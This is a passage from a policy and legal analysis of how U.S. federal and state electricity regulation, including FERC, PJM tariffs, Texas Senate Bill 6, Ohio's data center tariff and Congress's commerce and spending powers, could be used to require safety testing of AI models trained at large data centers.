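An off-grid campus still needs permits for its power plant, mostly from the state. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets the main standards and states usually issue the permits. A simple gas turbine plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year normally goes through a full federal-style review, which can add years. The threshold is lower in areas with poor air quality.

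Holbrook and colleagues use 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour as an illustrative emission rate for a plant with good controls. At that rate, a 500 MW plant running all year would emit about 480 tons. The limit in northern Virginia is 100 tons, so the campus would face a stricter review and have to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere in the area.

Developers can sometimes get a more lenient regulator by choosing where to build. xAI put the Colossus 2 power plant in Southaven, so its air permitting fell to Mississippi instead of Memphis's county. Mississippi let turbines run without a permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" units, a decision opponents are challenging in federal court. The state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026.

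FERC may still have authority over how the fuel is delivered. A gas pipeline that crosses state lines needs FERC's approval under the Natural Gas Act, and so does the pipeline planned for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for OpenAI and Oracle with 2.45 GW of fuel cells. That pipeline missed its August 2026 start date. FERC can attach reasonable conditions to its approval, but the Supreme Court's *NAACP* decision also covered the Natural Gas Act, so a condition about AI models would face the same objection as one in an electricity tariff. Within Texas, a developer can often avoid FERC by building a pipeline under the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator.

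A campus with a commercial nuclear reactor would generally need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even with no grid connection. The Atomic Energy Act lets the commission protect public safety and the "common defense and security", but the license is for the reactor. The commission could require protection for the reactor's controls, and perhaps for a data center whose swings in demand could disturb the reactor. It would struggle to justify testing an AI model that merely used the reactor's electricity, even if the model were dangerous.

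### Would a condition drive developers away?

Critics of a federal condition could argue that it would move frontier AI to Texas or off the grid, where the government has less influence. Developers do choose locations partly for the rules that apply there, and they can pay a great deal to avoid delay. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. For a 500 MW campus, that is $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $15 million a day.

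Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the campus might need a $2.5 billion plant. That is five or six months of revenue by Thomas's figures. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an AI company could earn it back in about 20 days. Their estimate is shorter because they count what the company makes by selling access to its models, whereas Thomas's figure is closer to what it pays to rent the computers.

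On either estimate, delay would matter more than the direct cost of complying. On Thomas's figures, a $100 million security program would cost the campus about a week of revenue, which is too little to justify building a power plant to avoid the condition. A testing requirement that delayed service for a year could justify one. A developer might also leave the grid if it thought its model would fail the test or feared that later governments would tighten the condition after it had built the campus.

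Leaving the grid brings delays and expenses that these revenue figures omit. New gas turbines are sold out past 2030. Smaller engines are easier to get, but the site still needs fuel, permits, skilled workers and spare generators. At xAI's first Memphis site, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps can wear out a generator's shaft, and the company installed large batteries to handle them.

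Off-grid power can also be less reliable. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at about 99.93%, or roughly six hours without power a year. Some developers plan for only 99% while they are off the grid, which means nearly 88 hours without power a year. That could be unacceptable for a service with millions of users, but a training run can save its progress and resume after an interruption. The training sites that a government would most want to test may therefore be among the easiest to take off the grid.

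Moving to ERCOT's grid in Texas would usually be easier than operating without a grid, because the campus could still use grid power for backup. It would have to join a long queue to connect, but a developer that had not yet chosen a site might well prefer Texas if PJM's tariff required model testing.

The current move off-grid is weak evidence of how developers would react to a safety condition, since no such condition exists. Pomerantz (2026) argues in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* that developers are leaving because utilities connect them too slowly, with waits of five to seven years in some places. He proposes that governments offer data centers faster connections in exchange for terms that benefit other customers. A safety condition could be one of those terms, much as the Institute for Progress suggested for site security. But FERC couldn't make that offer in ERCOT, because it doesn't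 control the connection queue there.

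## What can states require on their own?

Texas controls a connection queue outside FERC's jurisdiction, but every state has some power over data centers that the federal government lacks. States regulate retail service and power plants, and they also have a general power, which Congress lacks, to pass laws for public health, safety and welfare. A state can therefore impose requirements directly on a data center, such as the Virginia campus.

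| State power | Who uses it in Virginia | What it could mean for the 500 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Retail tariffs and service contracts | The State Corporation Commission | Minimum payments, collateral, operating rules, and its place in line for power cuts |
| Approval of power plants and lines | The commission | Whether anyone may build the plant or line that the campus needs |
| Service territories | The legislature and the commission | Whether the campus must buy from Dominion |
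| Land use | The county, under powers the state gives it | Whether the company may build, and limits on noise or generators |
| General lawmaking | The legislature | Almost any duty on the campus or the AI developer that federal law and the constitutions allow |

A state's use of these powers can affect how FERC's powers apply. For example, Virginia lets customers above 5 MW buy power from a licensed competitor of Dominion. If the campus did so, it might be able to buy unbundled transmission, and PJM's tariff could then apply to it more directly.

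### The duty to serve

A utility with an exclusive territory must serve everyone there who accepts its reasonable terms. The duty comes from common-law rules for businesses such as inns and ferries, and most states have since written it into their utility statutes. Virginia's statute requires a utility to provide adequate service at reasonable rates to anyone along its lines who wants it.

Despite this duty, a utility can refuse a customer who won't pay or whose wiring is dangerous, and it can make a customer wait while it builds the necessary lines. In 2023 AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and much of the state, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because it was running out of transmission capacity. Two years later the state commission told it to end the pause once it had a new data center tariff, according to WYSU's *AEP Ohio to adopt separate rates for data centers* (2025).

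Courts have also long held that a utility can't withhold service over a "collateral matter", meaning one unrelated to the service. For instance, it can't disconnect a shop because the owner owes it money for a stove. Outside testing of AI models looks like a collateral matter too, so Dominion could not demand it on its own initiative.

A government with general lawmaking power can change that rule. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles authorized the city to cut off water and power to houses that held large parties that broke pandemic rules, and the city soon did so at a house in the Hollywood Hills. The parties had nothing to do with the grid, but the city had authority over public health and owned the utility.

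### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas passed its large-load law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It covers sites of 75 MW or more, and the state commission may lower that threshold. The law has four main parts.

- **Disclosure.** A customer must tell the utility whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, which helps to expose duplicates. It must also describe its backup generators.
- **Cost.** A customer must pay for a study, show that it controls the site and contribute to the cost of connecting it.
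- **Curtailment.** Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during rolling blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have a site with large backup generators either run them or use less power. The law does not require a site to own generators.
- **Co-location.** A large load that wants to share an existing power plant's connection needs approval from the commission, which can attach conditions.

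The commission adopted the co-location rule first, and the Texas Register published it in April 2026. In July the commission let an AI data center locate beside a wind farm if the center could cut its demand quickly in a grid emergency. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggested the order could become a template for other sites.

On June 18 the Texas commission approved a new process in which ERCOT studies large loads in batches instead of one at a time. The queue had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Customers who let ERCOT reduce their power use when local lines are full can connect through a separate path. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside the process, although the American Public Power Association notes that it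 may still have to register with the commission.

Texas also imposed the first of the three sample conditions. On July 9 the commission voted unanimously for ride-through rules intended to prevent cascading outages (Webb 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

The main connection rule took longer to finish, and the final version was weaker than the draft. In March the commission proposed a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 500 MW campus $25 million. The final rule of September 18 dropped that fee and kept a flat $100,000 charge to start a study. A project can also fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). A developer with a doubtful project therefore has less reason to leave the queue.

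In August, Governor Greg Abbott had already ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the queue, which had grown to 474 GW (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

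Abbott's demand went well beyond electricity. A governor could use the same method to ask who will train AI models at a site and how they will protect the weights. But if a developer were denied a connection for refusing to answer, it could argue that Senate Bill 6 doesn't authorize the question, and a court would have to look for some other basis in Texas law.

Virginia could copy only part of the Texas system. Texas regulates both retail service and transmission within ERCOT, while the federal government regulates PJM's studies and transmission terms. Virginia could still require disclosure through Dominion's retail tariff. It could probably also tell Dominion to cut power to data centers before homes, since FERC's October order against PJM treated the choice of which retail customers to cut first as a state decision.

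### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Ohio used a tariff instead of a new law. On July 9, 2025, the state commission adopted a settlement among AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025). The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW.

These customers must pay for up to 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. The previous maximum was 65%. If the 500 MW campus were in Columbus and needed only 300 MW one month, AEP Ohio could bill it for 425 MW, compared with 325 MW under the old terms. According to the law firm Vorys, a contract gives the site up to four years to build up its demand, then runs for at least eight more. Companies without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must post more collateral.

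Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. News From The States reported that they and several manufacturers wanted a 50 MW threshold, lower minimum payments, easier exits and the same rules for other energy-intensive customers. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, argues that their plan would have moved more costs onto household bills.

The commission singled out data centers because it thought they carried risks "not present with other types of customers" (quoted by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute). If demand for AI fell, many data centers could cut back at once and leave other customers to pay for the lines. This financial reason for treating data centers differently would not support a rule about dangerous models.

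AEP Ohio told the commission that the new terms had cut its projection of new demand by 81%, from 30,000 MW to about 5,700 MW. For comparison, the combined demand of all its Ohio customers has recently peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The drop suggests that many of the requests were speculative, but some developers may have gone to another state or decided to generate their own power. In April 2026 the commission also let AEP Ohio add a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

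Virginia has taken a similar approach. In November 2025, its commission approved a new rate class, starting in January 2027, for Dominion customers that use 25 MW or more and have steady demand. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution and 60% of their contracted generation. The Virginia campus would pay for at least 425 MW of transmission and distribution and 300 MW of generation.

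### How many tariffs and moratoria are there?

By early 2026, utilities had proposed or adopted dozens of large-load tariffs in more than half the states. The number in force is harder to determine because lists often combine approved tariffs with pending ones, and some utilities have several. The tariffs commonly require minimum bills, long contracts and exit fees.

Counts of moratoria also vary. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 temporary or permanent local bans since 2023, most from 2026. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Neither figure shows how many bans were in force in December, because many pauses were short and other cities have added new ones.

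Voters supported tighter controls on data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Six days after the midterm elections, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its data center pause until June 30, 2027.

The bans may have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to come online in 2027. A ban doesn't delay construction in a town where nobody planned to build. McGuireWoods gives a much larger estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects.

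New York and Texas both imposed pauses in 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14 paused the state environmental agency's review of incomplete permit applications for data centers of at least 50 MW while another agency studies their effects. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that the order doesn't stop local permits and exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI developer might argue that a site for training models is used mainly for research. Texas's pause applied to grid connections and was still in place in late September.

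Other states have considered going further. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. Maine's legislature voted to freeze approvals for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, as Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reported.

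### Has a state tied electricity to AI safety?

The state measures above deal with electricity bills, reliability, water, noise and land. None makes access to electricity or a building permit depend on the safety of an AI model. The clearest proposal to connect data centers with AI safety is a federal bill that would halt their construction until Congress requires the government to review AI products before release (S&P Global, 2026).

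States have also regulated frontier AI separately from electricity. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and to report serious safety incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both states enforce their laws with fines, up to $1 million per violation in California. Neither law requires outside testing before a model is released.

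New York has a frontier AI law and a pause on data centers, but different agencies administer them for different purposes. An office within the financial regulator oversees AI developers, while the environmental and utility agencies run the pause. The legislature could connect the two by making a large data center's permit depend on its tenant's compliance with the AI law.

### Why a legislature has more freedom than a commission

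A state commission has much the same problem as FERC, because its powers come from laws about utilities. Some commissions, including Virginia's and California's, also get powers from the state constitution, but those powers too mainly concern the companies the commissions regulate.

In *Massachusetts Electric v. Department of Public Utilities* (1994), Massachusetts's highest court held that the state's utility regulator had no general authority to protect the environment. The regulator had told electric companies to count the wider environmental damage from power plants when they chose new supplies, even if customers would never pay for that damage in their bills. A commission that required model testing on its own would be in a similar position, though other states' courts could read their own statutes more broadly.

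A state legislature can pass any law that the federal and state constitutions allow and that federal law doesn't displace, so it doesn't need authority from an electricity statute. Virginia, for example, could require an outside test of every frontier model trained in the state and forbid Dominion to serve a large training site without a certificate from the tester. Dominion would only have to check for the certificate, not judge the model.

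The legislature would still have to decide whether cutting off electricity was the best way to enforce the rule. A fine can target the developer that broke it, but a rich company could ignore a fine more easily than a loss of power. Cutting power to a campus could also stop hospitals, banks and other tenants from using their computers there. Under either penalty, the developer could move its next training run to another state.

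### How far federal law limits the states

A state can't use its power over retail customers to set wholesale prices. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), Maryland wanted a new gas plant built because it feared a shortage, so its commission made utilities sign 20-year contracts with the developer. The developer would sell the plant's capacity in PJM's auction. If the auction price was below the contract price, the utilities would pay the developer the difference, and if it was above, the developer would pay them.

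The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the program. FERC had approved the auction as the way to set the price of capacity, but Maryland guaranteed the plant a different price on condition that it sold its capacity in that auction. Justice Ginsburg's opinion was narrow and left room for states to support new plants in ways that don't depend on the plants' sales in the wholesale market.

Virginia could therefore require the campus to pay for new generation, but it could not finance the plant through a contract like Maryland's. *Hughes* would be a weaker objection to a rule about model testing, because such a rule would not set a wholesale price. Virginia could also refuse to let Dominion serve a developer whose model had not been tested, but it could not order PJM to delay the transmission study, because FERC claims authority over those studies.

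The Constitution's commerce clause also stops states from favoring their own businesses or placing clearly excessive burdens on interstate trade. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not reserve a company's hydropower for the state's residents. Likewise, Virginia couldn't help Virginian AI companies compete by exempting them from a testing rule.

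A rule that treated all developers alike would be easier to defend. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. A developer could still argue that fifty different testing systems would make a national business unworkable. After *Ross*, that argument would be unlikely to defeat a rule limited to models trained in Virginia, but it might be stronger against one that tried to control models trained and sold elsewhere.

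### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the president's advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state AI laws. It also put some states' broadband funding at risk.

The order made an exception for data centers by barring the advisers from proposing to displace otherwise lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. Ride-through rules, minimum payments and zoning seem to fit that exception. A rule that withheld electricity until a developer tested its model would be harder to classify, because its supporters could call it a data center rule and the administration could answer that its purpose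 was to regulate AI models.

The exception covered only the proposal to Congress, so it did not stop the task force from suing over a data center rule. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force needs a legal basis for its lawsuits, such as the commerce clause or an existing federal statute.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In March the White House sent Congress recommendations that would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their zoning authority over data centers. New York and Texas imposed their pauses a few months later. A state that wants lasting control over data centers therefore has a political reason to write its rules about land, water and electricity, even if its lawmakers are also worried about AI.

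### Should states be able to file changes with FERC?

Some states also want more influence over PJM's tariff, which their own laws can't change. The Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's state commissions, has proposed sharing the right to file tariff changes under section 205 of the Federal Power Act.

Former FERC chairman Kelliher objects that the plan would force utilities to file changes they oppose and consider unjust and unreasonable. Section 205 provides for filings by public utilities, and a state is not a public utility. Kelliher's objection is especially strong if FERC imposes the arrangement, because *Atlantic City* bars FERC from making utilities give up their filing rights.

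States outside PJM have gained a role by agreement. Commissioner Mark Christie pointed out in a FERC proceeding that states in the MISO and SPP regions had some section 205 rights over how to divide transmission costs, while PJM's states had none. The think tank R Street argued in its *Testimony on FERC Technical Conference Regarding PJM Governance and Stakeholder Reforms* that PJM's board could share its filing rights over the adequacy of power supplies. On this view, the Act lets utilities and PJM share their rights voluntarily.

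Ari Peskoe has argued that FERC has more room than this to change who controls regional transmission. Academic comments to FERC from RTOGov (2026) draw on his 2021 and 2023 articles to propose reforms to PJM's governance. One argument for that position is that *Atlantic City* protected utilities' right to propose rates for their own facilities, while PJM also files rules for a regional system that FERC approved. FERC can use section 206 to change the arrangements behind those rules if it finds them unreasonable. A utility could reply that section 206 lets FERC correct a bad tariff but not give another party the utility's right to propose the next one.

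The Organization of PJM States (2026) supported in court a FERC rule that gives states a role in transmission planning. It argued that FERC can't fix unreasonable transmission rates without working with the states. States approve the lines and their residents pay for them, so a plan that states reject may never get built.

PJM (2026) wants stronger filing rights. It needs its members' support to change some of its rules, including those for regional planning. PJM and the transmission owners tried to move the planning rules into the tariff, where changes would not need that support, but the members "soundly rejected" the idea, in the words of the D.C. Circuit, and FERC also rejected it.

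The utilities AEP and PSEG support major changes at PJM, and AEP favors a bigger role for the states, Utility Dive reported. Power producers and large customers are more cautious. They told FERC that investors won't spend billions of dollars on new plants if PJM or the states can bypass members' votes and suddenly rewrite the rules, according to Latitude Media. States could answer that slow decisions also carry risks for investors and customers when demand is growing quickly.

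In July FERC chair Laura Swett gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms and threatened to impose reforms if they failed, as E&E News' *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* reported. FERC scheduled a dispute resolution process to start on September 1.

With a filing right, Virginia could ask FERC to approve a ride-through requirement or a new way of dividing transmission costs without first persuading PJM. But like PJM, it could not use a filing to add model testing to the tariff.

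## What could Congress require of states or of data centers?

A state legislature could require outside testing of every frontier model trained in the state, but Congress can't order it to. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as letting Congress regulate people and companies, but not order state governments to regulate them. Congress can still ask states to consider a rule, pay them to adopt one, or regulate data centers itself.

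### The rule against commandeering

In 1985 Congress passed a law to make each state arrange for the disposal of its low-level radioactive waste. A state that missed the final deadline would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any resulting damage. The Supreme Court struck down that penalty in *New York v. United States* (1992). Justice O'Connor reasoned that Congress had made states choose between regulating as Congress instructed and taking ownership of the waste, and that it had no power to impose either. She also worried that voters would blame state officials for a policy that Congress had forced on them.

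In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress can't make state or local officers carry out a federal program, even when the task is small. The law in that case required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress also can't forbid a state from passing a law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting.

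The validity of a federal AI safety law would therefore depend on whom it addressed. Congress could cut off power to a campus with untested models by forbidding Dominion to provide service, since Dominion is a company. But it couldn't get the same result by ordering Virginia's utility commission to refuse service, and under *Murphy* it probably couldn't do so by forbidding Virginia to authorize it.

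City-owned utilities are part of state government, but Congress can regulate them when it treats them like private businesses. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld limits on selling drivers' personal information because the limits applied to private resellers as well as state motor vehicle departments. A ban on serving untested sites could therefore cover Memphis's city utility if it also covered companies like Dominion.

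### A duty to consider federal standards

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) requires state commissions to consider standards that Congress wrote for retail electricity service, such as charging more at times of high demand. It doesn't require the commissions to adopt any of them.

Mississippi sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Justice Blackmun reasoned for the majority that Congress could have displaced state regulation of utilities altogether, so it could let the states keep regulating on condition that they considered its standards. Environmental Law Reporter (1982) describes the duties as "conditions on continued state regulation". Justice Powell objected to the part of the law that dictated the commissions' procedures, so the Court upheld that part by only five votes to four.

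In her partial dissent in *FERC v. Mississippi*, O'Connor wrote that PURPA would "conscript state utility commissions into the national bureaucratic army". She also thought the choice Blackmun described was not a real one, because a state can't simply stop regulating its utilities. Ten years later, her opinion in *New York* distinguished PURPA instead of overruling *FERC*. A duty to consider a standard remains valid because the state can still decline to adopt it.

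Under PURPA, a state commission must give public notice and hold a hearing on each standard. It then decides, in writing and on the evidence, whether the standard would serve the law's goals of conserving energy, using utilities' facilities efficiently and charging fair rates. If it declines to adopt the standard, it must publish its reasons. The Energy Secretary may take part and argue for adoption but can't overrule the decision. Larger utilities that no state commission regulates, including many city utilities and cooperatives, must go through the process themselves.

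Congress added more standards in 1992, 2005, 2007 and 2021, with mixed results. In 2006 Kentucky's commission considered the 2005 standards on smart metering and on connecting customers' own generators. It adopted neither, but the process did lead it to tell utilities to offer large customers a trial of real-time prices. Net metering, which credits customers for power they send back to the grid, became common, but many states had adopted it before Congress made it a federal standard in 2005, so PURPA accounts for only part of its spread.

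### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In 2026 the House tried to add a PURPA standard for data centers. An April draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) covered new retail customers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site. Their rates would have to recover the full extra cost of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve them, even if they left early. Before building an upgrade, the utility would have to get a financial guarantee or contribution from the customer.

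State commissions would have a year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide. The draft excused a state that had already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one or put one to a vote in its legislature. Virginia might have qualified for this exemption because of the rate class its commission approved for Dominion's large customers in 2025.

House committee leaders later narrowed the bill to data centers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill* reported that the committee approved it 52–0, and the full House passed it 417–3 in September. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that a Senate vote to take up the bill then failed 57–43, short of the 60 votes needed.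 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" because states could reject the standard.

The House's ratepayer protection bill might have changed little even if every state had adopted what it proposed. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" an existing shift toward large-load tariffs, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

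Congress could add an AI safety standard in the same way, but PURPA lets a state commission adopt a standard only to the extent that state law allows. A commission with authority only over utilities could hold a hearing on model testing and then find that it had no power to require the testing. The state legislature would first have to grant that power, and Congress can't force it to do so.

### Paying states to act

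Congress can also offer states money on conditions it couldn't impose directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said a grant's conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require anything unconstitutional. The offer also can't be so large that it becomes coercive, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

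In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held by seven votes to two that Congress had coerced the states. Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and threatened to withhold all existing Medicaid money from states that refused to take part in the expansion. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The money made up more than 10% of the average state's budget.

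A new grant for AI oversight would probably satisfy both cases. For example, Congress could pay Virginia to hire inspectors if the state required a test certificate before Dominion supplied power to a frontier training site. Congress would have more trouble tying highway money to model testing, because the two are barely related. The president can't add such conditions on his own, since Congress sets the terms of federal spending or authorizes an agency to set them.

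A small grant might not persuade the states that matter most. Virginia's legislative auditors put the value of its sales tax exemption for data centers at $928 million in fiscal 2023. A state that gives up that much revenue to attract data centers may want a lot of money before it adopts a rule that could drive them away. If Texas refused the grant, developers could also readily build there instead.

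### Federal rules where a state declines

Congress can avoid commandeering states by setting a federal rule and letting a state run its own program instead, as long as the program is strict enough. A state that declines breaks no law, and a federal agency then regulates companies there directly. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for strip mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), and O'Connor approved of it in *New York*.

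Electricity law already has a limited federal backstop. In 2005 Congress let FERC issue permits for power lines in certain corridors when a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that a state which had rejected a line had not withheld approval, so FERC couldn't overrule the rejection. Congress changed the wording in 2021 to cover rejections, but FERC had still not used the authority two decades after getting it. A backstop for data centers would need a clear definition of a state's refusal and a federal agency with enough staff to act when a state declined.

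### Would the commerce power cover AI data centers?

To regulate data centers directly, Congress would rely on its constitutional power over interstate commerce, which probably covers every large AI site. A 500 MW campus, even an off-grid one in Texas, uses chips bought from other states and countries, and its tenant normally sells access to its models nationwide.

According to the syllabus of *FERC v. Mississippi*, the legislative history supported Congress's conclusion that limited federal regulation of retail electricity sales was essential to protect interstate commerce. Even Justice O'Connor agreed that the commerce power supported PURPA. Congress chose to leave retail sales to the states in the Federal Power Act, and it can amend the Act to change that.

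A developer could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), where the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity, to argue that a model it trained for its own research and never sold was not commerce either. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such use, taken together, could affect the national market. Training a frontier model costs far more and has a much clearer connection to a national market.

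Other parts of the Constitution might give a developer better arguments. It could claim under the First Amendment that model weights are speech and that mandatory testing before release unconstitutionally restrains their publication. Courts haven't settled how far the amendment protects weights. The objection would be stronger against a ban on releasing a model than against a duty to guard its weights, and very weak against a rule about voltage dips.

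If Congress made loss of power a penalty, it would also have to provide a fair procedure. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility had to tell customers how they could dispute a bill before it cut them off. A campus with billions of dollars of equipment would have a strong claim to a hearing, except perhaps in an emergency.

### A wider mandate for FERC or a separate AI license?

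Congress could amend the Federal Power Act to require FERC to make AI safety a condition of electricity service. Congress could instead require AI developers to hold a license, and cut off their power only if they kept operating without one.

| | Wider mandate for FERC | Separate AI license |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Utilities and other buyers of transmission, plus data centers if Congress names them | AI developers, and the companies that run their computers |
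| Who judges the models | An outside body whose certificate FERC accepts, unless FERC hires its own experts | The licensing agency |
| Texas and off-grid sites | Covered only if Congress extends FERC's authority to them | Covered |
| First penalty | Delay or refusal of service | A fine or suspension of the license |
| Role of electricity | The main means of enforcement | A last resort |

FERC already has hearing procedures, and it accepted PJM's registry of large loads in October. If Congress gave FERC the new task by law, the objection in *NAACP v. FPC* that Congress never told the agency to pursue the goal would no longer apply. But Congress would also have to write exceptions to the limits on FERC's authority over retail sales and city utilities, and decide what to do about sites with no grid connection. FERC would also have to enforce rules about software, which it has little expertise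 to assess.

A license puts the duty on the company that decides what to train, even when that company rents its computers. Suppose the developer at the Virginia campus lost its license but continued a training run. The agency could ask a court to order the campus operator to switch off that developer's servers without shutting down the other tenants. If the operator refused, the court could order Dominion to disconnect the site. At an off-grid campus, the court could order the owner of the power plant to do so.

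The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would come close to requiring a license for the most powerful models. Developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's evaluations before deploying such a model, or pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine might not deter a large developer, since it is only about 7% of the daily revenue that Thomas's estimates imply for a 500 MW campus, which would lose all of that revenue if its power were cut off.

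Cutting the power is a limited penalty because it stops one site without destroying the model. A developer with a copy of the weights could still run the model on rented computers elsewhere, which a license requirement would at least make illegal too. A license therefore seems better for enforcing rules on model testing and weight security. FERC would be better placed to enforce rules about how a site operates on the grid.

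### Bills that would give FERC more to do

Members of Congress have mostly proposed widening FERC's mandate so that it can deal with costs and delays. In January 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen and seven other Democrats introduced the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would have FERC make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they need and require grid operators to set up a separate queue for data centers. According to Rep. Tonko's fact sheet on the bill, *Power for the People Act* (2026), data centers would get priority if they brought their own generation and batteries, reduced pollution and created good jobs.

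Neither good jobs nor model testing has anything to do with voltage. FERC would have trouble adding a good-jobs criterion to a tariff by itself, but Congress could require one, and could require proof of model testing in the same way. The bill was still in committee when the House version appeared in April.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would order FERC to issue a final rule on connecting large loads to the transmission system. *Senate bill would make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which includes a federal queue for sites above 50 MW. Such a law would settle whether FERC has authority over the connection itself, a question the agency left open in June. Representative Greg Landsman's H.R. 8033 would apparently go further and require federal approval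 of retail rates for the largest data centers (Congress.wiki, 2026).

Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, also wanted FERC to set rules for very large electricity users. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* notes that his GRID Savings Act would change FERC's role and that he agreed with Energy Secretary Wright about federal authority over their connections to the grid.

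Heinrich then helped write the only major bill on data center power that Congress has passed. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) is mainly about speeding up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants. The Senate approved it 62–33 on November 19 and the House 249–176 on December 1. It then went to President Trump, who had promised to sign it (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

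*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bill would direct federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. States could use the money to reduce other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

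These provisions concern money and reporting, so under *NAACP* FERC probably couldn't use them to require model testing. But BAAJA shows that Congress can pass a law on data centers' electricity within about ten weeks of its introduction.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed using data centers to force Congress to regulate AI. They announced their bill on March 25, 2026, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates the House version to June 24.

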